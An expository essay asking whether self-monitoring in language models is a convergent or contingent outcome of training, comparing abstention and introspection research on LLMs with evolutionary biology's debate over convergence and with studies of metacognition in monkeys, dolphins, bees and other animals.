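# Is self-monitoring a convergent outcome of training or a contingent accident?

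## What is self-monitoring, and what would make it convergent?

A system self-monitors, or has metacognition, when it tracks its own states or performance and uses that information to guide what it does. A student who leaves blank the exam questions she would get wrong is monitoring herself. Some language models behave similarly, and others hardly do. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%.

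The two models get nearly the same share of questions right. If o4-mini had declined 52% of the questions at random, its share of right answers would have dropped from 24% to about 12%. The newer model declined that many and still got 22% right, so if the two know roughly the same amount, it would have got most of the declined questions wrong. Something in the model, or in the way it reads a question, separated the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

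A model that knows more is not necessarily better at this sorting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, also measures guessing, as wrong answers divided by all the questions a model failed to get right. In autumn 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%), but Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Cohere's Command A+ (14%) had the three lowest rates of guessing.

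Does nearly any capable system come to monitor itself, or does that take particular choices of data, architecture and training? Biologists similarly ask whether eyes and wings would evolve again if evolution started over. The definition of self-monitoring above concerns only function, so a system can satisfy it whether or not it is conscious.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends. For each input, the network computes another set of numbers, called activations, layer by layer on the way to its output. Researchers usually mean the activations when they refer to a model's "internal states".

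In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not consistently answer as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so. In supervised finetuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimisation, mainly done through direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers to favour the preferred one over the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and is rewarded for those that people liked or that a program verified, such as the solution to a maths problem.

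The whole training sequence is public for the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Training the larger base model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. The team used supervised finetuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into two variants, one that reasons at length before answering and another that answers directly. They made a third variant, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The stages overlap somewhat, because late in the base model's training the team deliberately mixed in instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare it for post-training. A base model may therefore already have seen a good deal of text that looks like an assistant at work.

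### Five capacities under one name

Researchers use "metacognition" loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, find no agreed definition for language models, and note that the word often means only that a model reflects on its output and revises it. They divide the subject into monitoring (judging how one is doing) and control (changing what one does as a result). For the question of convergence a finer division is more useful:

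1. Having calibrated confidence. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives a 70% chance of being right, about 70% are right.
2. Acting on that confidence, for instance by declining a question or looking something up.
3. Predicting or describing one's own behaviour, such as which of two options one would choose.
4. Detecting changes in one's internal activity, as when an experimenter adds the activation pattern of a known concept and the model notices (concept injection).
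5. Checking and correcting one's own reasoning before settling on an answer.

The evidence on confidence and its use counts against treating these five as one ability, so good evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the rest. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can drive behaviour. The team first measured four models' confidence on a thousand multiple-choice questions with no option to decline. When they then offered that option, the earlier confidence predicted which questions a model would decline, with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of rival explanations such as the type of question. To test whether confidence caused the behaviour, they altered the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the activations towards the pattern typical of high confidence made the model decline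 less often, and pushing them the other way made it decline more often. Following research on human and animal decisions, the team treats forming confidence and the rule for using it as separate stages.

The stages can also fail separately. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave twelve versions of small open models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, an explicit rule to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding one line to the prompt, which limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain", raised that to 91%. Yet with the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Moon then told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they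 no longer had to estimate it. They still did not apply the rule, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following it in clean steps and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

The models in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues were several times larger and did decline to answer more often as the stated threshold rose, so size may account for part of the difference. Either way, a high rate of declining is weak evidence by itself. In the SimpleQA comparison, the number of right answers that remained points to self-monitoring, not the 52% rate of declining.

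Self-correction is even further from the other capacities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without step-by-step reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and forced each clue to fit. A reasoning model wrote down three candidates (a pencil, coffee beans, a candle), objected that height and drowning have little to do with how pencils and candles are made or used, and answered "a coffee bean". It did all of this checking in written text and could have done the same with a stranger's draft, so we can't infer from its success whether it can detect a change in its own activations.

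A model may likewise need little beyond general knowledge to predict its own behaviour. A model trained on text about chatbots can predict that its answers will be polite and long-winded, even if it cannot identify which of them are wrong.

Training pressures also differ across the five. Reinforcement learning on maths problems rewards a model for catching its own mistakes, but doesn't directly reward it for noticing an injected concept. So one of the five could arise in nearly every capable system while another depended on a single developer's choice of data.

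### Introspection in the strong sense

Some of these capacities involve reports about the system itself, which can be held to a stricter standard. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that an accurate self-report counts as introspection in the strong sense only if it involves both privileged access and second-order computation.

Privileged access means that a system's report about itself depends on its internal states and that nobody could work it out from the input alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates this with hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, whereas other people have to go by your face or your words. The paper also describes a doubtful case in which a language model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. When the prompt asks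 for a "factual" sentence, the model generally reports a low temperature, but anyone who read the prompt could make the same guess.

Basing a test's correct answers on a model's activations does not guarantee that the test requires privileged access either. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations they produced in a model, and found that the model could learn from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the representations of the input words before any layer of the network had processed them, and these classifiers did as well as the model or better. The groups could therefore be predicted from the input, without access to the activations that defined them.

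Second-order computation is harder to define. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, so that dependence isn't enough to make a computation second-order. A model that labels a film review as gloomy uses its internal states, but nobody calls that introspection. Some part of the processing must also represent a state *as* a state of the system. Singh and colleagues compare this with programming languages, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

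Their best example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation pattern passes a threshold. If tampering usually makes the pattern larger, the printed sentence will usually be true, and it will be true because of what is happening inside the system, so the rule has privileged access. Yet nothing in the rule represents "my activations" or "altered", and one could replace the sentence with any other without changing how the rule works.

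The tripwire and a real monitor print the same words, so to tell them apart, Singh and colleagues suggest looking for cases of large activations without tampering and cases of tampering that leaves activation size unchanged. They would also want to see the signal carry over to other kinds of abnormality, and to see the rest of the system use it as information about its own processing, for example by hedging. They concede that none of this is decisive, since philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also requires such a representation. It adopts a definition from the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey, under which a report has to arise from a representation of the internal state and not from a direct translation of that state into words.

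A system can meet one condition without clearly meeting the other. Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses, and the models did this better than other models could. Singh and colleagues observe that a model might do this by simulation. Asked whether its answer to some question would begin with a vowel, it could compute the answer internally and check the first letter. An outsider with only the prompt cannot do that, so the model's access would be privileged, but the model would not have represented its answer as a state of its own.

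The strong standard is stricter than the definition of self-monitoring. If the tripwire also made the system stop and ask for help, the system would be tracking one of its own states and using the result to guide what it does, which is a crude form of self-monitoring. Failure on second-order computation is a reason to withhold the word "introspection", but not to deny that the system has a useful functional capacity.

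There is also a less demanding view of self-knowledge, the inferential view, which Singh and colleagues associate with the philosopher Peter Carruthers. It holds that people know their own minds largely as they know other people's, by interpreting evidence. Some experiments on humans fit this account. People often invent explanations for their own behaviour, and their sense of having memorised something can come from mere familiarity with the material. A language model that declines a question because the topic looks obscure and models tend to fail on obscure topics would have self-knowledge of this kind, without observing its own activations.

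These views lead to different expectations about training. Inference about oneself requires general reasoning ability and some facts about the system, so it could plausibly develop along with general competence. A dedicated mechanism for inspecting one's own states is additional machinery, and something in training would have to favor it.

### Convergence as a matter of degree

The terms "convergent" and "contingent" come from a dispute about the history of life. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, call an outcome merely contingent if it depends on an event that might not have occurred, however likely that event was. Life on Earth is merely contingent on nucleic acids, even though asteroid impacts seem to create them readily. An outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that the vast majority of alternative histories would lack. In robustly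 convergent systems, by contrast, very different histories can still lead to the same outcomes. A convergent trait arises repeatedly from different starting points because of the problem it solves.

We can write P(*C* | *K*) for the share of training runs meeting some set of conditions *K* that end with capacity *C*. If the share is high, and stays high as *K* widens to include other architectures, datasets and methods, *C* is convergent. If the share falls sharply without a particular ingredient, *C* is contingent on that ingredient. If the ingredient is also rare among the runs that meet *K*, *C* is radically contingent relative to *K*.

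A contingent capacity can be widespread and predictable, which makes its contingency easy to overlook. If detecting internal changes required preference optimisation, and developers almost always applied it, the capacity would turn up in almost every assistant on the market and still be contingent. Powell and Mariscal point out that an observer in the age of the dinosaurs might have foreseen the asteroid and the rise of the mammals after it, but that rise would still have depended on the asteroid. Similarly, an engineer who can reliably produce a self-monitoring model by repeating a training recipe has shown that the recipe works, but not whether other recipes would produce the same result.

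Whether a trait counts as convergent or contingent also depends on the starting point. Powell and Mariscal note that a trait might be robust once complex multicellular life exists, even if the origin of complex cells was a fluke. They grade repeated traits by specificity, independence and scope, so robustness is a matter of degree, and the same system can be predictable from a nearby starting point but not from a more distant one. For example, calibrated confidence might appear in every large network trained on human writing and still depend on that writing, which is full of people expressing doubt.

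So whether self-monitoring is convergent or accidental has no single answer, even for one capacity. It is more tractable to ask which conditions the capacity depends on, because experiments can remove them one at a time. The Olmo 3 family allows a small version of this test, since its RL-Zero variant skipped the supervised finetuning and preference optimisation that the other variants went through. If a capacity appeared in RL-Zero as well as in the others, it could not depend on either of those steps. It might still depend on the instruction and reasoning data that Ettinger and colleagues had mixed into the training of their shared base model.

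## How do biologists judge whether a trait was bound to evolve?

Unlike AI developers, who can leave out one stage of training and compare the results, biologists can't rerun the history of animals without a particular asteroid. They have only one history to study, and for decades they have argued over how much they can infer from it about how evolution could have gone differently.

### Replaying the tape of life

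In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to a distant point and replaying it from slightly different conditions. His main example was the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when most of today's major animal groups appeared alongside many strangely built animals that later died out. Gould thought that no biologist watching at the time could have picked the survivors by their anatomy, numbers or way of life. He thought survival was close to a lottery and that a replay would have left different body plans. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) gives the example of *Pikaia*, a Cambrian animal whose extinction would, on Gould's view, have left a world without vertebrates.

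Early accidents have lasting effects because of the way embryos develop. Powell explained the reasoning in a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. An embryo begins as a single cell, and each step of development builds on the ones before it. Once a lineage has added many later steps, a mutation that changes an early one tends to disrupt all the steps that follow. Evolution can therefore keep adjusting the details of a body plan but can hardly replace it.

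The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose research on Cambrian animals had inspired Gould, came to defend the opposite view, as Turner and Margenot point out in their review of *The Deep Structure of Biology* (2008), a collection that Conway Morris edited. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he argued from convergent evolution. Large brains had arisen independently more than once, and he thought that if humans had not evolved, something more or less identical would have, sooner or later.

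George McGhee gathered many more examples. Orgogozo reports that he counted at least 49 animal lineages that independently evolved organs for detecting light. He sorted these organs into six types, from simple patches of light-sensitive cells to camera eyes with a single lens, and found that each type had evolved at least five times. The marsupials of Australia and the placental mammals of the rest of the world evolved thirteen matching forms, including a wolf, an anteater and a flying squirrel. McGhee was confident enough to predict that any large, fast swimmer in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look much like a porpoise or a shark.

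On this view nature has already run Gould's experiment many times on a small scale, and the results keep coming out alike.

### Why counting repetitions is not enough

Powell and Mariscal agree that convergent evolution can serve as a natural experiment, but they object to treating every repetition as equal evidence. Gould accepted that evolution repeats itself. He granted that physical laws shape organisms in a general way, so streamlining in both fish and squid is consistent with his view. He also expected related animals to evolve similar traits again and again, because they inherit similar ways of building a body. Crustaceans, for instance, have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding appendages, each time using developmental pathways they already shared. Gould thought those pathways could easily have been different.

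Counting how many times a trait evolved independently can't establish whether it was bound to evolve. Suppose that 100 lineages each have an independent 5% chance of evolving some trait. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, so nearly every history contains the trait, with five origins on average. Now suppose that lineages have this 5% chance only if their common ancestor had a certain developmental quirk, which appears in one history in a thousand. The trait is then missing from at least 999 histories in a thousand, but a biologist in a history with the quirk would still see about five origins.

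Powell and Mariscal call repeated evolution *Gouldian* when it results from selection acting on inherited machinery that is a radically contingent accident. They call all other repetition *true convergence*. Shared machinery alone doesn't make a repetition Gouldian, because most evolutionary histories might produce that machinery anyway. Also, not every built-in bias comes from the accidents of one lineage. For example, the hammerhead ribozyme, an RNA molecule that cuts itself, has evolved many times, quite possibly because of general features of how genetic sequences map onto structures.

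A trait can be absent from most lineages and still be nearly inevitable somewhere, as in the first of the two imaginary cases, where 95 lineages out of 100 lacked it. So the roughly 70 lineages with simple eyespots that never evolved an eye with a distinct lens do not by themselves show that lensed eyes are a fluke. Powell and Mariscal stress that radical contingency concerns how often a trait appears across whole histories, so a few truly independent origins can count heavily against radical contingency, no matter how many lineages lack the trait.

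To support inevitability, then, repetitions have to bear out three premises:

1. The problem that the trait solves is pervasive in the history of life.
2. It has only a few workable solutions.
3. Selection can reach those solutions from many starting points, in spite of what each lineage has inherited.

Each premise can be false even when there are many examples of convergence. Biologists often have to guess what problem a trait solves, and animals that share a habitat don't always face the same problem. Orgogozo notes that many animals in snowy places are white, presumably for camouflage, while the snow flea is dark and conspicuous. It may have no predators to hide from and more to gain from absorbing sunlight. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes do face the same problem, extracting beetle larvae from wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and aye-ayes use a long, thin finger. The problem had more than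 one workable solution, and which one each lineage could evolve depended on its ancestry.

Lizards of the genus *Anolis* have repeatedly evolved the same set of body forms on separate Caribbean islands, each form suited to a particular habitat. Some researchers presented this as a direct contradiction of Gould. Powell and Mariscal reply that the islands isolated the lizards geographically but not developmentally. All the populations started with nearly the same genes and embryos, so we can't tell from the results whether the same forms evolved because of the habitats or because of a tendency the lizards already shared.

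### Specificity, independence and scope

Powell and Mariscal therefore grade each repeated trait on three measures. One of these, *specificity*, is the number of features that the separate instances share. Blubber is more specific than insulation, since fur and feathers also insulate. Vague traits are more likely to recur, so we learn little from their recurrence. Even Gould expected animals in cold places to keep warm somehow. McGhee's prediction about Europa is appealing because it blurs this distinction. If "very similar" to a porpoise means streamlined, the prediction is probably right, and Gould would have agreed. But if it means having fins, a tail and a backbone, the only evidence comes from vertebrates, which already had the backbone.

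*Independence* is the degree to which the instances arose without the same inherited developmental causes. Distance on the family tree gives a first estimate, so a trait found in both insects and vertebrates usually counts for more than one found in twenty species of lizard. For example, insects evolved a drum-like hearing organ more than 20 times, and vertebrates evolved a structurally similar one through very different development. But distance can mislead, because distant relatives sometimes still use the same ancient genes. Experiments that disable a gene are a more direct test, since they show which features the gene controls.

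Genetic studies of stickleback fish provide an example of repeated evolution with low independence. Sticklebacks in isolated glacial lakes have repeatedly lost most of their pelvic armour. Orgogozo describes a survey of 13 such populations, nine of which had separately lost DNA from the same short region, which switches on a gene called *Pitx1* in the developing pelvis. The deletions happened independently, but they all broke a switch that the fish had inherited. This pattern lets us predict how sticklebacks in another such lake will evolve, but we can predict little about other animals from it.

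*Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (Ord and Summers, 2015) surveyed ten years of published reports of repeated evolution in animals. The number of reports fell steeply as the evolutionary distance between the animals grew. If ancestry made no difference, most repeats should occur between distant relatives, because any species has far more distant relatives than close ones. The decline was pronounced for anatomy and much weaker for behaviour and physiology. It was also weak where different structures did the same job. Biologists may be quicker to notice and report similarities among close relatives, which would exaggerate the trend. Still, the survey gives some reason to expect that a behavioural capacity such as self-monitoring would depend less on ancestry than the shape of a bone does.

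*Scope* is how common a trait's necessary conditions are, whether in the surroundings or in the organism. The rarest condition limits the scope. More than 70 lineages of insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants, but none would have done so if ants had never existed. Plants evolved vessels for carrying water far fewer times than they evolved flowers suited to beetles. The vessels are still better evidence of inevitability, because the physics of moving water is the same everywhere, while beetles may exist only on Earth.

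Flowers adapted to hummingbirds score high on specificity. They are odourless, brick-red, trumpet-shaped and full of nectar, and they have evolved nearly 20 times. Their independence is low, because all the instances arose in closely related groups of plants that already had flowers. Their scope is also narrow, because they need nectar-feeding birds, which are themselves the product of a long and particular history. The flowers are therefore evidence that plants with a certain inheritance, living among certain birds, tend to evolve this way, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a different history would produce anything similar. Live birth, by contrast, has evolved more than twice as often, in much more distantly related lineages and through very different developmental machinery.

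### Eyes and the gene they share

Image-forming eyes are a much stronger candidate for a trait that was bound to evolve. A camera eye has a specific arrangement of cornea, lens and retina, and versions of it exist in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods, jellyfish and their relatives, and even some single-celled organisms. Such eyes are useful in a wide range of environments, because light is nearly everywhere and the laws of optics don't vary. The materials are also easy to come by, since different animals make transparent lenses from a variety of proteins.

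It is hard to tell whether eyes evolved independently in different animals. Animals as different as flies and mice use versions of the same gene, Pax-6, to start eye development. Many biologists also think that the common ancestor of all animals with a left and a right side already had both main types of light-sensing cell. Gould took Pax-6 as a sign that eyes were a product of shared history. If so, they are Gouldian repetitions, like the loss of armour in sticklebacks.

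Powell and Mariscal give three replies. First, the common ancestor probably had no complex eyes, even if it had the gene and the cells, so later animals did not simply inherit their eyes from it. Second, gene-manipulation experiments indicate that Pax-6 triggers eye development but does not determine the features that make separate eyes alike, such as the arrangement of lens and retina. By contrast, breaking the switch for *Pitx1* is exactly what removes the stickleback's armour. Third, light-sensing cells may have been likely to originate even if they did so only once, though Powell and Mariscal leave this point open. They conclude that complex eyes are robust, given animals that can sense light at all.

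A more recent argument goes further and questions whether shared genes are evidence of shared accident in the first place. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, modelled the evolution of a new organ. They wrote the activity levels of *n* regulatory genes as a list *X*, the ideal values of *k* traits as a list *z*, and the effect of each gene on each trait as a table *C*. The organ is ideal when

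*CX* = *z*,

which amounts to *k* equations with *n* unknowns. When an organ has few traits that matter and many genes are available, infinitely many settings of the genes will do, and separate lineages can settle on different ones. As *k* approaches *n* the choice narrows, and when the two are equal there is at most one solution.

The team then simulated 20 lineages with 50 regulatory genes each. They first let the lineages drift apart, then selected all of them for the same organ. The more traits the organ had, the more similar the lineages' gene activity became. Complex organs such as eyes might therefore come to rely on the same genes in different lineages because few other combinations work, rather than because the lineages' ancestors had a primitive version of the organ.

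This weakens the objection from Pax-6 without removing it. The simulated lineages all started with the same 50 genes, so the model can't show whether that set of genes was an accident. And when the team also let the effects of the genes evolve, the lineages' gene activity became less alike. Powell and Mariscal concede more generally that any apparent case of true convergence could turn out to be Gouldian because of an unknown shared cause. Only data from life elsewhere could rule that out.

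### Traits that arose only once

A single known origin doesn't prove that a trait evolved by accident, partly because the fossil record is incomplete. Ord and Summers summarise a study by the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij, who compared adaptations that seem to be unique with adaptations that evolved repeatedly, over the whole history of life. Apparently unique adaptations made up a larger share the further back he looked. Gould's theory doesn't obviously predict this trend, but gaps in the fossil record would produce it. If five lineages evolved a trait long ago and four died out without leaving fossils, the trait would now look unique. Vermeij concluded that convergence has probably been frequent all along.

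His argument removes a reason for believing in accident but supplies little evidence for inevitability, since the fossils could be missing because the animals never existed. A likely trait could also appear only once if the first lineage to evolve it took over the opportunity and left later lineages nothing to gain.

One origin is even less informative for traits that an observer needs, as Powell pointed out to Carroll about intelligence. Only intelligent beings can ask how common intelligence is, so whoever asks must come from a history in which it evolved at least once, however rare such histories are. But it need not have evolved twice for someone to ask, so a second, independent origin is evidence in a way that our own case is not. The same holds for self-monitoring, which people plainly have and would need in order to wonder about it.

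### Replaying evolution in the laboratory

With microbes, biologists can run something close to Gould's experiment. Many of these experiments are highly repeatable. In one that Orgogozo describes, researchers grew 115 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* at 42.2°C, when their ancestor was used to 37°C. After 2,000 generations, every population did better in the heat than the ancestor had. The researchers identified more than a thousand mutations, but most seemed to affect just two molecular pathways. In another, eight populations of yeast adapted to a shortage of sulfate. Of the 16 clones the researchers sequenced, 15 had extra copies of the same gene for taking sulfate into the cell, and the other had mutations within that gene.

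These populations had identical ancestors and faced a simple problem, so repetition was to be expected. In 1988 Richard Lenski began a longer experiment, founding twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain and feeding them a little glucose each day. Their liquid medium also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations used the citrate. Then one began to use it and grew far denser than before, while the other eleven still did not.

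The change might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any of the populations at any time. Or it might have needed a fairly ordinary mutation that was useful only after earlier ones had occurred. Lenski's laboratory could test these explanations because it had frozen samples of every population at regular intervals. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski revived bacteria from different points in the successful population's history and let them evolve again. If one rare mutation was enough, old and recent samples should have had the same chance of success.

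Replays from the original ancestor and from samples of the first 15,000 generations never produced the ability to use citrate, although the team tested trillions of cells. Some replays from later samples did. At least one earlier mutation had evidently made the ability more likely to evolve, even though that mutation alone did not let the bacteria use citrate. The probability of evolving the ability therefore depended on where in the population's history the replay began.

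Scott Minnich's laboratory later selected directly for growth on citrate and obtained *E. coli* with that ability within about 100 generations. The trait depended on an unusual history under Lenski's conditions but arose easily under stronger selection, so Lenski's results alone do not show that it is radically contingent. The conclusion from a replay depends on the starting point and the selection pressure, and changing either can reverse it. Replaying also suits neural networks, because developers can save intermediate versions and restart training from any of them.

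### Do animals monitor themselves?

To tell whether self-monitoring evolved once or many times, biologists first need to know which animals have it. Studies of people mostly ask them how sure they are, but Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, note that such verbal reports can't be used to compare species. Researchers look at what animals do instead. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (2024) describes three designs. An animal may be able to seek more information before choosing, bet on a choice it has made, or decline a hard task in favour of an easier one or a smaller but certain reward. The last design, the opt-out task, is the most common.

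The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming describes a pioneering version in *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (Scientific American, 2014). The psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin named Natua to press one lever after a high sound and another after a low one, with a fish for each correct answer. Some sounds were hard to classify. Smith then added a third lever, which replaced the current trial with an easier one. Natua came to use this lever mainly on hard trials, and used it more the longer he wavered between the other two.

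The most thorough evidence comes from rhesus monkeys. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes two of the experiments. Robert Hampton showed monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out again. On some trials they could decline the test and take a less attractive food. After longer delays, the monkeys forgot more and declined more often. When they chose to take the test, they still did well. Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on their answers. The monkeys saw six pictures, had to find one of them among nine, and then touched one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong. The low-confidence symbol brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

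An animal benefits from a bet of this kind only if it has some usable information about its own accuracy. If the large reward is worth three of the small ones, betting makes sense whenever the chance of being right is above one in three. An animal with no information about its accuracy could do no better than make the same choice every time.

Results from other species are more mixed. Rats can learn a version of the betting task, according to Fleming. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* also lists chimpanzees and orangutans among the species with evidence of metacognition. Capuchin monkeys, however, largely fail the opt-out task. Michael Beran and colleagues found that capuchins readily learned a third response when it meant "medium", between "sparse" and "dense" patterns, but hardly used it when it let them skip the same difficult patterns.

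Pigeons have mostly failed as well. When Jennifer Sutton and Sara Shettleworth let pigeons decline a memory test before seeing it, the birds did not selectively decline when their memory was poor. Honeybees did better on a visual task. Clint Perry and Andrew Barron rewarded bees for choosing the correct one of two targets, punished them with a bitter liquid for choosing the wrong one, and let them leave without choosing. The bees left more often when the choice was difficult, which raised their success rate, and they transferred this behavior to a new task.

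### What does opting out show?

Sceptics accept most of these results but doubt that they involve monitoring. A rule about sounds, for example, would produce the behaviour of the dolphin Natua. He had two categories, high and low, and a third lever that brought the most reward for sounds near the boundary between them. He could have learned to press the third lever for middling sounds in the same way that he had learned to press the first lever for high ones. Such a rule requires no information about the animal's own state.

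The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a subtler account, based on the strengths of the animal's beliefs and desires. On a hard trial, the animal has a weak belief that the sound is high and an equally weak belief that it is low, so it is only weakly inclined to press either lever. It is more strongly inclined to take the safe option, so it does. In this account, the strengths of the animal's beliefs affect what it does, but the animal never represents those beliefs as its own or as uncertain. This is the first-order reading of the evidence, because it involves only mental states about the world, not mental states about other mental states.

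Several results are hard to explain with the simplest rules. Hampton's monkeys had to decide before the test pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how hard the pictures looked. After equally long delays, they did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take, so they weren't simply declining whenever the delay was long. They must have used something that differed between trials with the same delay, most likely the strength of the memory. Kornell's monkeys kept betting sensibly when the team moved them from a perception task to a memory task, which a rule about particular stimuli can't explain. Capuchins mastered the "medium" category but not the escape, which suggests that opting out is more than a response to middling stimuli.

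This shows that the animal's behaviour depends on an internal cue, but it doesn't refute Carruthers, because a weak memory can produce a weak pull just as a middling sound can. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* explains that this matters because both kinds of metacognition that researchers distinguish require cues that arise within the animal and that others can't observe. In *procedural* metacognition, the animal follows a rule of thumb, such as seeking more information when something is hard to remember. In *declarative* metacognition, it also represents the rule explicitly. Natua's wavering is hard to classify because he could feel himself hesitate, but anyone at the poolside could see it too. He might simply have learned that hesitating goes with missing out on fish.

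Only one of these two objections rules out self-monitoring under the functional definition. An animal that only reacts to middling sounds is not monitoring itself, but one that declines because its memory is weak is tracking one of its own states and using the result, even if Carruthers is right that it never represents the memory as a memory. His argument applies to introspection in the strong sense, which requires second-order computation. The rhesus monkeys therefore qualify as self-monitors. The dolphin and the bees are less certain, because both could have been responding to features of what they heard or saw. Perry and Barron themselves discussed whether simple associative learning could explain the bees' behavior.

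### How many times did self-monitoring evolve?

Monkeys, apes, rats and dolphins are all placental mammals. Their common ancestor may already have had some ability to act on its own uncertainty, in which case the ability evolved only once among them. The capuchins complicate this only slightly, since they may have lost the ability, or may have it and not show it in this task. Even if it evolved separately in rhesus monkeys and rats, both lineages started with the same inherited mammalian brain, much as the *Anolis* lizards started with the same inherited body.

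Differences in brain anatomy weakly suggest that metacognition had more than one origin. According to Scientific American, the anterior prefrontal cortex, which is important for human metacognition, is smaller in monkeys than in humans and doesn't exist in rats. Fleming suggests that metacognition may have evolved in more than one form, perhaps as an implicit feeling of uncertainty that many animals share and as conscious self-knowledge that only humans have. But a brain area that evolved later might also have refined an older ability, so the anatomical difference doesn't establish a second origin.

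The bees matter far more than another mammal would, because their last common ancestor with mammals lived before the Cambrian animals that fascinated Gould. As Powell told Carroll, there is strong evidence that brains evolved separately in arthropods, vertebrates and cephalopods (which include octopuses). If bees really do monitor their own uncertainty, self-monitoring has at least two highly independent origins. Birds, whose brains are organised differently from those of mammals, could have added another, but the pigeons' failures leave that in doubt. *Metacognition in dogs* (Belger and Bräuer, 2018) describes the evolutionary origins of metacognition as still widely debated. The record supports one fairly secure origin, among mammals, and a possible second one among insects.

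That is a thin basis compared with the dozens of origins for eyes, and the other two measures only partly make up for it. The scope looks wide, since animals everywhere have to act on incomplete information, mistakes are often harmful, and waiting or looking again is often possible. The internal conditions are less clear, since capuchins face much the same problems as rhesus monkeys but don't seem to solve them in the same way. Specificity is low if the trait is defined as "declines difficult trials", because an animal following a rule about middling sounds would also fit that definition. Specificity is higher if the trait is defined as "declines when its own memory is weak, and does so across different tasks", but there is good evidence for this only in a few primates.

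Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence* (2020) makes the bolder claim that law-like evolutionary processes produce humanlike cognitive capacities, which should therefore be common in the universe. The exception is cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what the last one knew. Powell regards the abilities behind it as entirely contingent, and pointed out in the interview that humans lived without it for about 99% of their existence. Some of the best evidence for convergence again comes from bees, which can learn the concepts of "same" and "different" with shapes and then apply them to smells.

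Letitia Meynell reviewed Powell's book in "The Search for Ourselves in the Universe" (2021). She objects that at several key points Powell ignores contrary evidence and other plausible ways of thinking about the history of life. She considers the result at best a weak account of how minds could have evolved, a "Just-So story" that mixes science with speculation. She also finds the argument persistently anthropocentric, because Powell treats humans as continuous with other life but still uses them as the standard for judging it.

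Powell and Mikhalevich (2023), in *Wonderful Mind*, see convergence as a remedy for that fault. They argue that Gould's contingency and the study of convergent minds both count against the idea of evolution as progress towards humans. As an example, Powell's interview describes how researchers used to look for the human brain area behind some capacity and deny the capacity to animals that lacked the area. This made it nearly impossible to discover that another lineage had evolved the capacity by different means.

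That is a good reason to study bees, but it doesn't fully answer Meynell. Looking beyond the human brain changes which animals can qualify, but the list of capacities to look for may still come from human psychology. Self-monitoring is open to this criticism because the betting task began as an imitation of the confidence ratings that psychologists collect from people. An animal might handle uncertainty well in a way nobody has thought to test and be recorded as a failure. The opt-out task can produce the opposite error, since an animal can pass it without monitoring itself, as Natua's levers showed. Both errors would distort a count of origins, and both can recur when researchers give opt-out tests to language models.

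## What counts as an independent origin among trained networks?

Many language models now decline some of the questions they would get wrong. Self-monitoring could have arisen many times among these models or only once, depending on how much they share. To apply the biologists' test to them, we need equivalents of ancestors, inherited machinery, environments and replays.

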